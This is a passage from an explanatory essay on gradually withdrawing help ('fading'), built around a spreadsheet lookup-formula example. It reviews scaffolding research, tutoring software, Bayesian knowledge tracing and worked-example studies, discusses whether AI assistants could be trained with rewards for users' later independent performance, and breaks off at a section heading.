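# Fading help: can AI assistants be rewarded for making users more independent?

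## What is fading, and why apply it to AI assistants?

Fading means gradually reducing help as a learner becomes able to work alone. The idea comes from research on teaching, where a tutor who gave the same help in the last lesson as in the first would be considered a poor tutor. AI chat assistants mostly give the same help every time, and a growing number of researchers are asking whether they should.

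Suppose an office worker builds a sales report every Monday. She copies a lookup formula down a column, and it works in the first row but returns errors further down. She pastes it into a chat assistant, gets a corrected version within seconds and sends the report. The fault is the same every week. The formula searches a table in cells F2:G50, but when she copies it one row down, the spreadsheet shifts that range to F3:G51. The search then misses the table's top entry. Dollar signs in the cell references ($F$2:$G$50) keep the range fixed. After five Mondays she still doesn't know what the dollar signs do, though all five reports were correct.

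A good human tutor would handle those five weeks differently. In the first week, the tutor might well fix the formula, since the report is due, and show her why the range moved. In the second, the tutor might point to a broken cell and ask which rows the formula is searching. In the third, it might be enough to suggest looking at the range. By the fifth week, she would find and fix the fault herself, and the tutor would check the result afterwards, giving a stronger hint if she got stuck. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tells nearly the same story about a mentor whose student keeps returning with coding problems, until the mentor realizes that the student is only learning to rely on help. The paper calls current AI systems short-term collaborators that are very helpful in the moment but have no regard for what the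 help does to the person over time.

### Scaffolding

Researchers call the tutor's kind of help scaffolding, meaning temporary help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. The term dates from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which described a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle beyond their "unassisted efforts". The education writer Carl Hendrick points out that the paper was descriptive and based on observations of a single tutor, so it cannot show that the tutor's methods worked better than others. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick also lists the six things such a tutor does: get the child interested, simplify the task, keep the child working on it, point out the features that matter, manage frustration and demonstrate. Simplifying the task most resembles builders' scaffolding, because the tutor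 takes over the parts that are still too hard and leaves the rest to the learner. With the spreadsheet, that could mean writing the whole formula except for the range.

Van de Pol and colleagues' later review of a decade of research, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), defines scaffolding by three properties: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility.

Contingency means that the help depends on how the learner is doing, increasing after a failure and decreasing after a success. A tutor would break this rule by reciting the full explanation in week five to someone who had fixed the formula alone in week four, or by following a timetable of ever weaker hints while the worker was still lost. Fading is the overall decrease in help over the whole period. Transfer of responsibility means that the learner takes over the job, including parts that no hint covers, such as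 noticing that a column looks wrong. Help can decrease without this transfer. If the tutor stopped answering, the worker might take her formula to a colleague instead.

The contingency rule is well known, but the evidence for it is less secure. In *What it takes to tutor* (2025), Nienke Smit and colleagues repeated the classic 1978 experiment on the rule and found no effect on what children could do alone afterwards. According to Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, they tested 285 children, compared with 32 in the original, but Smit does not conclude that scaffolding never works.

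The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what they can do with guidance from an adult or a more able peer. Scaffolding belongs inside that zone, because the learner needs no help with easier tasks, and the helper ends up doing the work on harder ones.

The term "fading" came later than "scaffolding". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces it to a 1989 text by Collins, Brown and Newman, in which a master does less of the work as the apprentice learns the skill. Pea, a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory when the scaffolding paper was new, regards fading as essential to the concept. He prefers the term "distributed intelligence" for support that never fades, meaning that person and tool do the job together and nobody expects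 the person to manage without the tool. The spreadsheet fits that description, because a tutor would have no good reason to train the office worker to add up four thousand rows by hand. So before asking how an AI assistant should fade its help with a given task, we need to ask whether that help should be scaffolding at all.

### Tutoring software

Software offered help of this kind long before chatbots. An intelligent tutoring system is a program that sets problems, follows the student's work step by step and adapts to it. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes such programs as two nested loops. The inner loop runs once for each step, such as a line of algebra, and the program can mark the step right or wrong and offer a hint. The outer loop runs once for each problem, and the program can use its running estimate of the student's skills to choose the next one. Programs differ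 in when they give hints. Andes, a physics tutor, colors correct steps green and incorrect ones red, and gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also gives a hint, unasked, after two wrong steps in a row.

To do this, a program needs a model of the skill. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, wrote theirs as sets of if-then rules that together can solve the problems the student faces. One rule for the programming language LISP, for instance, covers how to get the second element of a list. Their LISP tutor compares what the student types, symbol by symbol, with the solutions the rules can generate. It makes no comment while the student is on a workable path, and responds at once to an error. It gives the correct next step, with an explanation, if the student asks or is floundering, which Anderson and colleagues define as making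 the same type of error three times or making two mistakes the program does not recognize. Working programs could therefore adjust help to a student's successes and failures decades ago, at least in subjects where somebody could write down the rules.

A general-purpose chat assistant handles a far wider range of tasks, with much less of this structure. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that the same assistant can be an explainer, an evaluator, a tutor or a solution provider, depending partly on how the user engages with it. When the office worker asks for a working formula, the assistant acts as a solution provider.

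### Assisted and independent performance

The five correct reports measure the worker and the assistant together, so they don't show how well the worker would do alone. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while help is available, and independent performance is how well the same person does such a task with the help removed. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson made this distinction for computers in general in *Partners in Cognition* in 1991. They separated effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects "of" the technology, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist, who may play more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, or may have a better sense of rhythm afterward.

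If the assistant can repair any lookup formula, the worker's reports come out right whatever she knows, so her assisted performance rises. Her independent performance depends on her own skill. In the theory behind the LISP tutor, people can learn facts by being told them, but they learn the rules of a skill only by using them. Pasting in a finished formula gives the worker no practice in finding the fault, so her own ability can stay flat while her reports improve.

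It can also fall, in two senses. She may get worse than she used to be, because an old skill weakens without use or because she has come to expect instant answers and gives up sooner, an effect that Liu and colleagues found in some of their experiments. Or she may improve a little, but less than she would have by struggling alone. People do learn by struggling alone. In the logic-puzzle study in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), participants who never asked for AI help nearly doubled their correct answers per minute over the session.

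None of this is unique to AI. According to the review *Learning versus performance* (2015), performance during instruction is often an unreliable sign of lasting learning. Wu and colleagues found a similar error with AI, where people's scores with help overestimated how they would do without it.

A person is dependent on an assistant if they do well with it but, without it, do no better than if they had never used it. Suppose the worker is given ten broken formulas after five weeks with the assistant. She repairs all ten with its help but only two alone, while a similar colleague who spent the same five weeks without any assistant repairs six. The worker is dependent. Now suppose she had spent those weeks with the human tutor instead, and repairs ten with the tutor beside her and eight alone. She still does better with help, as almost anyone with a capable helper would, but she does better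 alone than the colleague who had no help, so she is not dependent. A gap between assisted and independent performance is therefore a warning sign, but establishing dependence also requires a comparison with someone who had no help.

### How training shapes the help

An assistant's habits of helping come largely from its training, and the relevant part here is reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and training then makes whatever earned high rewards more likely. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do or say next. A chat assistant's policy takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. The horizon is how far into the future consequences still count toward the reward.

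Reinforcement learning can work even when the reward comes long after the action. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which learned from the final win or loss. A move that gave up stones early could still earn the full reward if the game ended in a win.

Developers of chat assistants started with a much shorter horizon. *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences. Training then tunes the original model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers began with single replies and later extended this work to whole conversations.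 The need for training over longer horizons has grown as developers use language models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, a trend that *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also notes.

For many purposes the short horizon does no harm. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained on single replies also did well in longer exchanges, whereas training over several turns made single-reply reasoning worse. They limit this conclusion to tasks where the question contains everything the model needs, and the office worker's question doesn't include what she will be able to do next month.

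Suppose people rate a finished formula 9 out of 10 and a hint 6. If the reward covers one reply, the finished formula scores higher. Extending the horizon to all five Mondays doesn't change this, because finished formulas total 45 and hints total 30. Rewarding an agent over a long task doesn't favor fading either, if the scoring stops when the task is done. A longer horizon makes fading possible, but the reward also has to count something that fading improves.

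### The proposal

The proposal is to reward the assistant for the user's later unaided performance. In week six, the worker would face a fresh set of broken formulas with the assistant switched off, and the share she repaired would count toward the reward for the replies she received in weeks one to five. Nobody would need to write a timetable for withdrawing help, because training would reinforce whichever pattern of help led to better work in week six, perhaps a full solution in the first week and a hint in the fourth. Liu, Christian and colleagues call for something close to this when they argue that AI systems should optimize for long-term human capability and autonomy. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a related idea to driving, with assistance meant to keep drivers safe now and make them more skilled later.

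Building such an assistant raises three problems: measurement, training and the conflict with getting the task done. Office workers do not normally take a test in week six, and a user who stops asking about lookup formulas may have mastered them or switched to another assistant. Even with a good test, the result arrives weeks after the replies it is supposed to reward, and reinforcement learning needs far more trials than real learners can supply. Finally, the worker has a report due on Monday and asked for a formula that works. She may not want to learn about dollar signs, and every hint she gets in place of an answer takes time she might rather spend on something else.

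## How does a tutor decide when to withdraw help?

On each of the five Mondays, the office worker's human tutor had to judge how much she could already do. Researchers have turned that judgment into rules. Some are simple enough for a person to follow from memory, while others need a computer to keep a running estimate of the learner's skill. All of them depend on seeing what the learner can do with little or no help, which an AI assistant often can't.

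### The contingent shift rule

The best-known rule, called contingency or the contingent shift rule, is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. To follow it, a tutor needs a scale of help to move up and down. David Wood's *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring* (2003) sets out five levels and illustrates them with the pyramid puzzle. The right-hand column below applies them to the lookup formula.

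| Level | What the tutor does | With the lookup formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general remark | "Have another look at that column." |
| 2 | Names something specific to do or look for | "Which rows is this formula searching?" |
| 3 | Adds a gesture, such as pointing | Asks the same question and highlights F3:G51 |
| 4 | Narrows the next move to a choice | "Should this range move when you copy it, or stay put?" |
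| 5 | Demonstrates | Types $F$2:$G$50 |

If the tutor asks which rows the formula is searching and the worker has no idea, the tutor highlights the range straight away. If the worker then fixes the formula, the tutor starts at level 1 or 2 the next time the fault comes up. Wood describes each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs, which the learner's response tests.

Wood considers the rule an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve in practice. Tutors have to remember how much help they gave last time and hold back while a learner struggles with something the tutor could do in seconds. When a hint fails, they often repeat it with more detail, which tends to obscure the point. Sometimes the learner ignores the hint and does something else useful, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a failure. Wood would follow the learner in that case, unless the skipped step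 has to come first. He also doesn't think there is a general answer to how long a tutor should let someone struggle before stepping in.

*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes QUADRATIC, an algebra program with five levels of help. The program sets the level of each new hint based on the last hint and how the pupil responded to it. If a pupil succeeds after a level 3 hint, the next hint will be at level 2. If the pupil asks for more help instead, the program gives a level 4 hint. The pupil decides when to ask, because the program cannot detect whether someone who has stopped typing is confused, thinking or resting.

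People use chat assistants in much the same way, asking for help when they want it. But when Wood and Wood tested QUADRATIC with 42 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who knew less algebra were worse at asking. After an error, they asked for help 11% of the time, compared with 27% for pupils who knew more, even though they were also less likely to correct the error on their own (33% against 59%). The 27% figure leaves out 11 of the stronger pupils, who made no errors or corrected nearly all of them.

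Frequent requests can mislead a tutor too. One girl, Hazel, asked for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, and seemed to be abusing it. She eventually stopped, and made one of the largest gains in the group. A program that refused help after a certain number of requests might have stopped helping her too early.

### Hint sequences

Tutoring software commonly uses a hint sequence, a fixed series of hints for one step that starts with a nudge and ends with the answer. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes three levels of hint in the Cognitive Tutors, the family of programs that includes the LISP tutor: a reminder of the current goal, general advice on reaching it, and the exact action to take. For the worker, these might be "the formula should always search the whole table", "you can stop a range from moving when you copy it" and "type $F$2:$G$50".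 The final hint, which designers call the bottom-out hint, lets a stuck student continue with the rest of the problem.

A student can click through the hints to the answer, so a correct step after the last hint is little evidence that the student has learned the skill. Cognitive Tutors allow for this by giving a student who needed help with a skill another chance to use it alone in a later problem, according to Koedinger and Aleven in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*.

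The evidence is less clear on who benefits from hints on request. Koedinger and Aleven cite a study of tutor logs in which students with little mastery of a skill gained no more from hints than from just trying the step. In the QUADRATIC study, however, among pupils who knew little algebra, those who tended to ask for help rather than risk an error learned more. Both findings come from observing what students chose to do, so neither settles whether a tutor should push weaker students toward hints.

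### Worked examples with missing steps

A tutor can also reduce help by starting with a worked example, which shows a problem with its solution steps filled in, and then removing the steps one at a time over a series of similar problems. The learner supplies the missing steps. LearnLab's short reference page *Fading* lists this method along with others, such as delaying feedback and lengthening the gaps between practice sessions.

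Repairing the lookup formula takes roughly four steps: find a broken cell, read the range it searches, compare that range with where the table is, and add the dollar signs. In backward fading, the tutor starts by showing the worker the first three steps and leaving her to add the dollar signs. In the next problem she also compares the ranges, and so on until she does the whole repair. In forward fading, she finds the broken cell herself in the first problem, and the tutor shows her the rest.

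Backward fading is easier for the learner at the start, because she only has to finish what somebody else has set up. Forward fading gives her early practice in spotting the fault, which she will need once nobody is there to point it out.

The simplest way to decide when to withdraw help is to follow a fixed schedule. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008) used one in *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving* for 11 geometry problems on four theorems about angles. The first six problems showed every step worked out. In problem 7, students had to work out the step for one theorem themselves. Each of the next three problems added one more theorem for them to work out, so they solved every step in problems 10 and 11.

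Every student got the same schedule. A student who was still confused about a theorem had to use it when the schedule reached it, and a student who had understood it immediately still read through the finished solutions. To avoid this, the tutor needs to estimate what each student has learned.

### Estimating skill from answers

Researchers call this kind of estimation knowledge tracing. The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) set out in *Knowledge tracing*. It treats each skill separately and assumes that a student has either learned it or not. Since the program can't observe this directly, it keeps a probability and updates it after every answer. It uses four numbers:

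- P is the current probability that the student knows the skill.
- T, the learning rate, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it at each attempt.
- S, the slip rate, is the probability that a student who knows the skill makes a mistake anyway.
- G, the guess rate, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the right answer anyway.

The update has two parts. The program first works out how likely it is that the student already knew the skill, given the answer.

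After a correct answer: K = P × (1 − S) / [P × (1 − S) + (1 − P) × G]

After a wrong answer: K = P × S / [P × S + (1 − P) × (1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill by attempting the problem.

New P = K + (1 − K) × T

Suppose a student has a 0.30 chance of knowing a skill at the start, with a learning rate of 0.10, a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20. She gets the first problem right without help. Either she knew the skill and didn't slip (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27), or she didn't know it and guessed correctly (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14). The chance that she knew it is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.34 for learning brings the estimate to 0.69.

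A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. The Cognitive Tutors count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so the program would stop setting problems on it after three correct answers. If she got the third problem wrong, the estimate would drop from 0.92 to 0.63.

Corbett and colleagues fit the starting probability and the three rates to the records of earlier students who worked through the same problems, then adjust them for each new student according to her errors on a set of required problems. They can check the result because the same numbers give her probability of getting the next problem right (0.41 before the first answer in this example, and 0.89 after the third). But the model has no term for forgetting, which matters more for someone who uses a skill once a week than for someone working through a lesson.

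Now suppose that an assistant supplies the answers. The student will usually hand in a correct answer whether or not she knows the skill, so her guess rate is effectively 0.90. The probability that she knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that she doesn't know it and answers correctly is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Given a correct answer, the chance that she knew the skill is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30, the same as before she answered. The correct answer provides no information about whether she knows the skill, because students who know it and students who don't are equally likely to answer correctly.

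The full update still raises the estimate slightly, to 0.37, but only because the learning term applies to every attempt. If this continued, the estimate would pass 0.95 after 26 answers, even if all 26 were wrong. A learning rate near zero would be more realistic for someone who pastes in finished formulas and gets no practice, and the estimate would then hardly move.

Researchers usually rule out settings like these. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page on the method, lists several proposed limits, including Joe Beck's suggestion that the guess and slip rates should sum to less than 1. Here they sum to exactly 1. With a guess rate of 1.00, the calculation would be absurd, since a correct answer would count slightly against the student and a wrong one would prove that she knew the skill.

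A developer could also make the opposite mistake by leaving the guess rate at 0.20 and counting the pasted formulas as the worker's own. After three correct reports, the program would put her at 0.98 and withdraw help, though she has learned nothing. An assistant that always answers can't use correct results to decide when to stop helping. To find out what she can do, it has to withhold help sometimes or look at what she managed before she asked.

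### Adaptive fading of worked examples

Salden and colleagues had to deal with the same problem, because a worked example also gives the answer away. Their solution was to show students the value of an angle and ask them which theorem justified it. The students' explanations then gave the tutor evidence even while it was doing the calculation for them. The adaptive version of the geometry lesson followed the fixed schedule up to problem 6, and after that it decided each step as follows:

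1. The tutor keeps a separate estimate for each theorem, using Bayesian knowledge tracing, and updates it whenever the student explains a step that uses the theorem.
2. While the estimate is still low, the tutor shows the step worked out and asks only for the explanation.
3. Once the estimate reaches 0.7, the tutor leaves the step blank, and the student has to find the value as well as explain it.
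4. If later mistakes bring the estimate below 0.5, the tutor shows the step worked out again until the estimate is back at 0.7.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.7 stops the tutor from switching back and forth after every answer. With the numbers from the earlier example, two correct explanations raise the estimate to 0.92, so the tutor blanks out the step. One mistake lowers it to 0.63, which is still above 0.5, so the step stays blank. A second mistake lowers it to 0.26, so the tutor shows the worked step again.

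The procedure assumes that a student who can name the right theorem is ready to try using it. Some won't be, but the procedure corrects this quickly by bringing back the worked step after a couple of errors. The researchers chose the two thresholds by hand, although a system could also use reinforcement learning to learn when to fade help.

### A language-model tutor that fades its help

A program can check whether a geometry step is right, but a chat tutor has to work out what learners mean, because they can write whatever they like. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (September 2026), Hou, Lee and colleagues tried to apply the contingent shift rule in a chat tutor that helps people write short Python programs. The tutor runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic.

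The researchers listed in advance the decisions each program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on one of them, the tutor first names the decision and points to where the answer can be found. If that doesn't work, it asks again with a specific hint. On the third attempt, it goes through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply the idea. If the learner still can't decide, the tutor makes that one decision, explains why, and continues from there. Whenever the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind, whereas QUADRATIC would have gone down one level.

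To check whether the learner has used the help, the program first searches their messages and written work for patterns that the researchers prepared for each decision. If the patterns are inconclusive, the language model gives a one-word verdict on whether the learner has resolved the difficulty. If that is also unclear, the program counts a long enough message as a success. This gives the learner the benefit of the doubt, so that the tutor doesn't keep adding help while they are making progress.

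In the test, 131 adults each wrote three programs in one sitting, using a different tutor for each. Besides the contingent tutor, they used one that answered every question and wrote code on request, and one that only asked questions until the learner gave up or reached a set number of rounds. Effort and frustration are average ratings from 1 to 5, and the other rows give the share of sessions.

| | Contingent tutor | Answering tutor | Question-only tutor |
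|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Learner asked the tutor to build something | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Tutor's own work went into the learner's workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Tutor surrendered the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

People put in about as much effort with the contingent tutor as with the question-only tutor, found it less frustrating, and got far more finished work out of it. For these two tutors, though, the last row counts only the sessions in which the learner gave up or ran out of rounds. The contingent tutor wrote complete programs into the chat about as often as the answering tutor did (0.89 and 0.84 per session), but it first asked the learner about the decisions involved.

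The study also classified what happened just before 515 of the 551 times the tutor reduced its help. Only 282 of these reductions followed an answer to the tutor's question. In most of the other cases, the learner had pasted in a plan or a program. A rule that required a correct answer first would have missed all of these cases.

Hou and colleagues then checked how often the tutor later had to make decisions that were still open when it reduced its help. The tutor had to make 30.3% of these decisions when the learner had given a proper explanation, but only 20.4% when the learner had just said that things were fine. The subject of the message mattered more than its depth. The tutor had to make 28.8% of open decisions when the message was about the decision at hand, and 40.3% when it wasn't. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check what a reply is about rather than how much it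 contains.

That seems sensible, but the measure is weak. A learner who says "it's fine" and stops asking may never give the tutor a reason to step in again, even if they understood nothing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show that people became better at programming alone, because nobody took a test without the tutor afterwards. Each person also used the contingent tutor for only one program. Fading here means going back to a light hint after a success, a much shorter process than the tutor's gradual withdrawal over five Mondays.

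### What open-ended chat lacks

Even this tutor relied on a good deal of structure from the researchers, who wrote the three tasks, listed the decisions in each, and prepared test cases to check the finished programs. The Cognitive Tutors also depend on set problems and a written-out model of the skills, as Corbett and colleagues point out.

A chat assistant has no such list of skills for the office worker. Her trouble could be with lookup formulas, cell references or checking her own work, and a separate estimate for each could lead to different decisions about help. Bayesian knowledge tracing also needs a slip rate, a guess rate and a learning rate for each skill. Developers estimate these rates from many students' answers to the same problems, but no comparable group of people is doing her sales report.

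The assistant doesn't choose the problems either. After a student needs help with a step, a Cognitive Tutor can assign a similar one to try alone. But a worker brings the assistant whatever is broken that day, and it may be weeks before she meets the same fault in a form that shows what she has learned.

The assistant also can't see most of her steps. She tries a few things in the spreadsheet and pastes in the version that didn't work, so the assistant can't tell whether she looked at the range first. Once she has the corrected formula, she usually has no reason to come back and explain it.

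A language model could fill some of these gaps by working out which skill a question involves, writing a practice problem and checking the steps of the student's solution. Hou and colleagues' study doesn't show how well a model would do this unaided, because people supplied the decisions and the tests.

The easiest evidence to get is often in the user's question. Suppose that in week four the worker writes, "The range moves when I copy this formula down and misses the top of the table. How do I stop it?" She has done three of the four steps in the repair before the assistant has helped her. If the assistant has a record of the earlier weeks, it can detect that she has improved and offer a hint about the dollar signs. Without that record, it has no earlier attempt to compare this one with.

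## Does withdrawing help gradually improve what learners can do alone?

In several experiments, learners who saw worked steps disappear one at a time did somewhat better on a later test than learners who got no worked steps or lost them all at once. Other experiments found no difference in how much students learned, though in some, students took less time when help faded. Most of this research used short lessons in subjects such as geometry and physics. Very little of it compared fading with help that never stops, which is what a chat assistant offers.

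### Fading worked steps in examples

*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) tested fading in two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of the German school system. Both classes had a 45-minute physics lesson on the cost of running electrical devices, with four tasks of three steps each. One class of 20 students studied a complete worked example, then one with the last step missing, then one with the last two steps missing, and finally solved a whole problem. The other class, of 15 students, twice studied a complete example and then solved a whole problem. Students in both classes therefore worked out six of the twelve steps themselves, but the help disappeared gradually in the first class and all at once in the second.

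Two days later, both classes took a test. Some questions measured near transfer, which means using what was learned on a new problem with the same structure. For the office worker, that would be fixing a broken lookup formula in a different report. Other questions measured far transfer, where the structure is different but the same principles apply. For her, that might be fixing a percentage formula that should always divide by the same total.

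The class with faded examples did better on near transfer. But one of the researchers taught both classes and knew which result the team expected. There was also only one class per method, so some other difference between the classes could have produced the gap. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they randomly assigned 54 psychology students at Mississippi State University to the two methods. These students learned about probability from a computer program, which began fading by leaving out the first step rather than the last step.

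| | Faded examples | Example, then whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| School lesson: near transfer | 79% | 62% |
| School lesson: far transfer | 36% | 21% |
| University: near transfer | 54% | 44% |
| University: far transfer | 39% | 43% |
| University: steps correct during practice | 66% | 52% |

After the researchers adjusted for students' prior knowledge, both near-transfer differences were statistically significant, but neither far-transfer difference was. In the university experiment, the two groups spent about the same time learning, so extra study time doesn't explain the result.

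Renkl and colleagues think fading worked by preventing mistakes. Students who had to supply only one step at first made fewer errors during practice, and when the researchers adjusted for those errors, the advantage on near transfer disappeared. This would also explain the lack of far transfer, since making fewer mistakes doesn't require thinking about why a method works. The adjustment can't prove this explanation, though, because students who were learning more for some other reason would also have made fewer mistakes.

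Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill later tried to get both near and far transfer by prompting students to explain the steps to themselves while the worked steps faded. *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003) reports medium to large effects of this combination on both in two experiments, with no extra learning time.

In the two experiments from 2000, both groups ended up solving a whole problem without worked steps. The results favor a gradual transition over an abrupt one, but we can't tell from them how either group would have compared with students who kept reading complete solutions.

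### Adding faded examples to tutoring software

Problem solving with no support is a weak comparison for worked examples, and critics argued that the examples might lose their advantage against good tutoring. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary Cognitive Tutor, which already gives feedback and hints, with a version that also had faded worked examples.

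This was part of a longer project on geometry in Germany and the United States. Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, in *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, list its results, including six completed studies of fading:

| Study | Students | Result compared with the ordinary tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory, Germany | 50 | Same learning in less time |
| 2. Laboratory, Germany | 30 | Better understanding of concepts, in less time |
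| 3. Laboratory, US | 45 | No difference in learning or time |
| 4. Classroom, US | 51 | Adaptive fading better on a delayed test |
| 5. Laboratory, Germany | 57 | Adaptive fading better than fixed fading and the ordinary tutor combined |
| 6. Laboratory, US | 62 | No difference in learning or time |

Studies 4 and 5 are the most relevant to an AI assistant, because the tutor faded its help according to each student's progress. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) describes the laboratory version in detail. The researchers randomly assigned students to adaptive fading, fixed fading or the ordinary tutor, with 19 students in each group. The students took the same paper test straight after the lesson and a week later.

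The adaptive group scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the other two groups combined on the first test, and 0.59 higher on the second. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.59 puts the average student in the adaptive group ahead of about 72% of students in the other two groups.

That is a useful gain from a session of about 90 minutes, but the evidence is weak. The 0.49 result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. The comparison also combines learners who had fixed fading with learners who had no examples. Scores rose in the expected order, from no examples to fixed fading to adaptive fading, but this doesn't establish that adaptive fading beats a fixed schedule.

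In the classroom study, the adaptive group's advantage over the ordinary-tutor group on the delayed test was much larger, at 0.96 standard deviations. But that comparison included only 22 students, so the true effect could be far smaller.

Otieno and colleagues also reanalyzed the laboratory data to see what best predicted a student's later score. Mistakes in naming the theorem behind an angle's value correlated at −0.65 with near transfer on the first test, compared with −0.34 for mistakes in the value itself. A week later, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.16. Asking why a step works may therefore be a better guide to whether to withdraw help than checking the answer. However, naming a theorem from a glossary is a narrow kind of explanation, and an office worker would have to explain her formula in her own words.

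### The same learning in less time

Results with chemistry students were less encouraging for learning but better for speed. McLaren, Koedinger and Yaron, in *Studying the Learning Effect of Personalization and Worked Examples*, report three studies with 63, 60 and 81 students at a university and several high schools. One group solved every problem with a software tutor, while the other alternated between studying a worked example and solving a problem with the tutor.

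The examples didn't increase learning in any of the three studies, but students who used them spent 21% less time on the material. All three studies tested students on problems like the ones they had practiced. None included a delayed test, so they would have missed a later benefit like the one in the geometry classroom.

LearnLab's *Worked example principle* suggests that the examples added so little because a student who clicks through to the last hint turns any problem into a worked example. The group without examples could therefore get much the same help when they wanted it and stop using hints when they no longer needed them.

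Two other studies also found that worked examples saved time. Weitz, Salden and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, studied college students in a statistics course. On calculation problems, students who started with worked examples took 18 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for those who had tutoring throughout. They scored lower on the test, at 55% against 63%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2015), in *The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples*, found that studying examples took 46% to 69% less time than the other methods tested.

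These results support giving the office worker a full solution in the first week, provided she studies it. They don't show that she should get another in the fifth week, because the students in these studies were all learning something fairly new.

### The assistance dilemma

If the tutor refuses to fix the worker's formula, the worker might discover that the range moves when she copies the formula, and remember this because she found it herself. Or she might spend twenty minutes changing the wrong cells. If the tutor fixes the formula, the worker sees a solution she might never have found, but she may send the report without thinking about it.

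Koedinger and Aleven called this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* explains that help gives students information they wouldn't produce on their own, but can make them less engaged or keep them from forming lasting memories. Withholding help makes them build the knowledge themselves, but may frustrate them and waste their time.

Koedinger and Aleven regarded it as an open problem to develop a theory for weighing these benefits and drawbacks and deciding how much help a tutor should give. The right amount depends on what the student already knows and what the lesson is for. A rule for finishing a lesson quickly could differ from one for remembering the skill a month later.

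"Amount of help" also covers several things. A tutor can show an example or set a problem, correct a mistake immediately or wait, and use concrete numbers or abstract symbols. In a chapter for the OECD, Koedinger cites earlier work that lists 30 such dimensions. Even if each had only two settings, there would be more than a billion combinations, too many to test one by one.

LearnLab proposes measuring how the best level of help along each dimension changes with the student's knowledge and the goal. These measurements would allow predictions but require many experiments. Researchers know most about how the best level changes with the student's knowledge.

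### When help stops helping

Help that is good for beginners can become useless or even harmful once they know more. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

In a 2001 study, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues taught trade apprentices to write programs for industrial control circuits. Some studied worked examples while others solved problems. Beginners learned more from the examples, but this advantage disappeared as they gained experience, and eventually solving problems worked better.

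The usual explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. A beginner who has to search for a solution may have no capacity left to notice the general method. A worked example removes the search. But someone who already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again. She has to match the written steps to what she knows, and she loses time she could have spent practicing.

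This is the strongest argument for fading. A beginner in week one is more capable by week five, so if the best amount of help falls as skill rises, a tutor who never changes the amount will at some point give too much or too little. The argument doesn't depend on how many steps the tutor removes at a time.

A newer experiment suggests that memory is also involved. In *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance than example study* (2025), 166 Dutch fifth-graders either studied worked examples in mathematics or solved practice problems. The two groups did about the same among children tested five minutes later, but among those tested a week later, the children who had solved problems did better, and this held for both simple and complex tasks.

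This could be because solving a problem makes people retrieve the method from memory, which strengthens that memory, while reading an example doesn't. If so, a developer who tested users right after a chat could conclude that reading a full solution was as good as practice. The developer would find the difference only by testing them again a week later.

### Constant feedback and the guidance hypothesis

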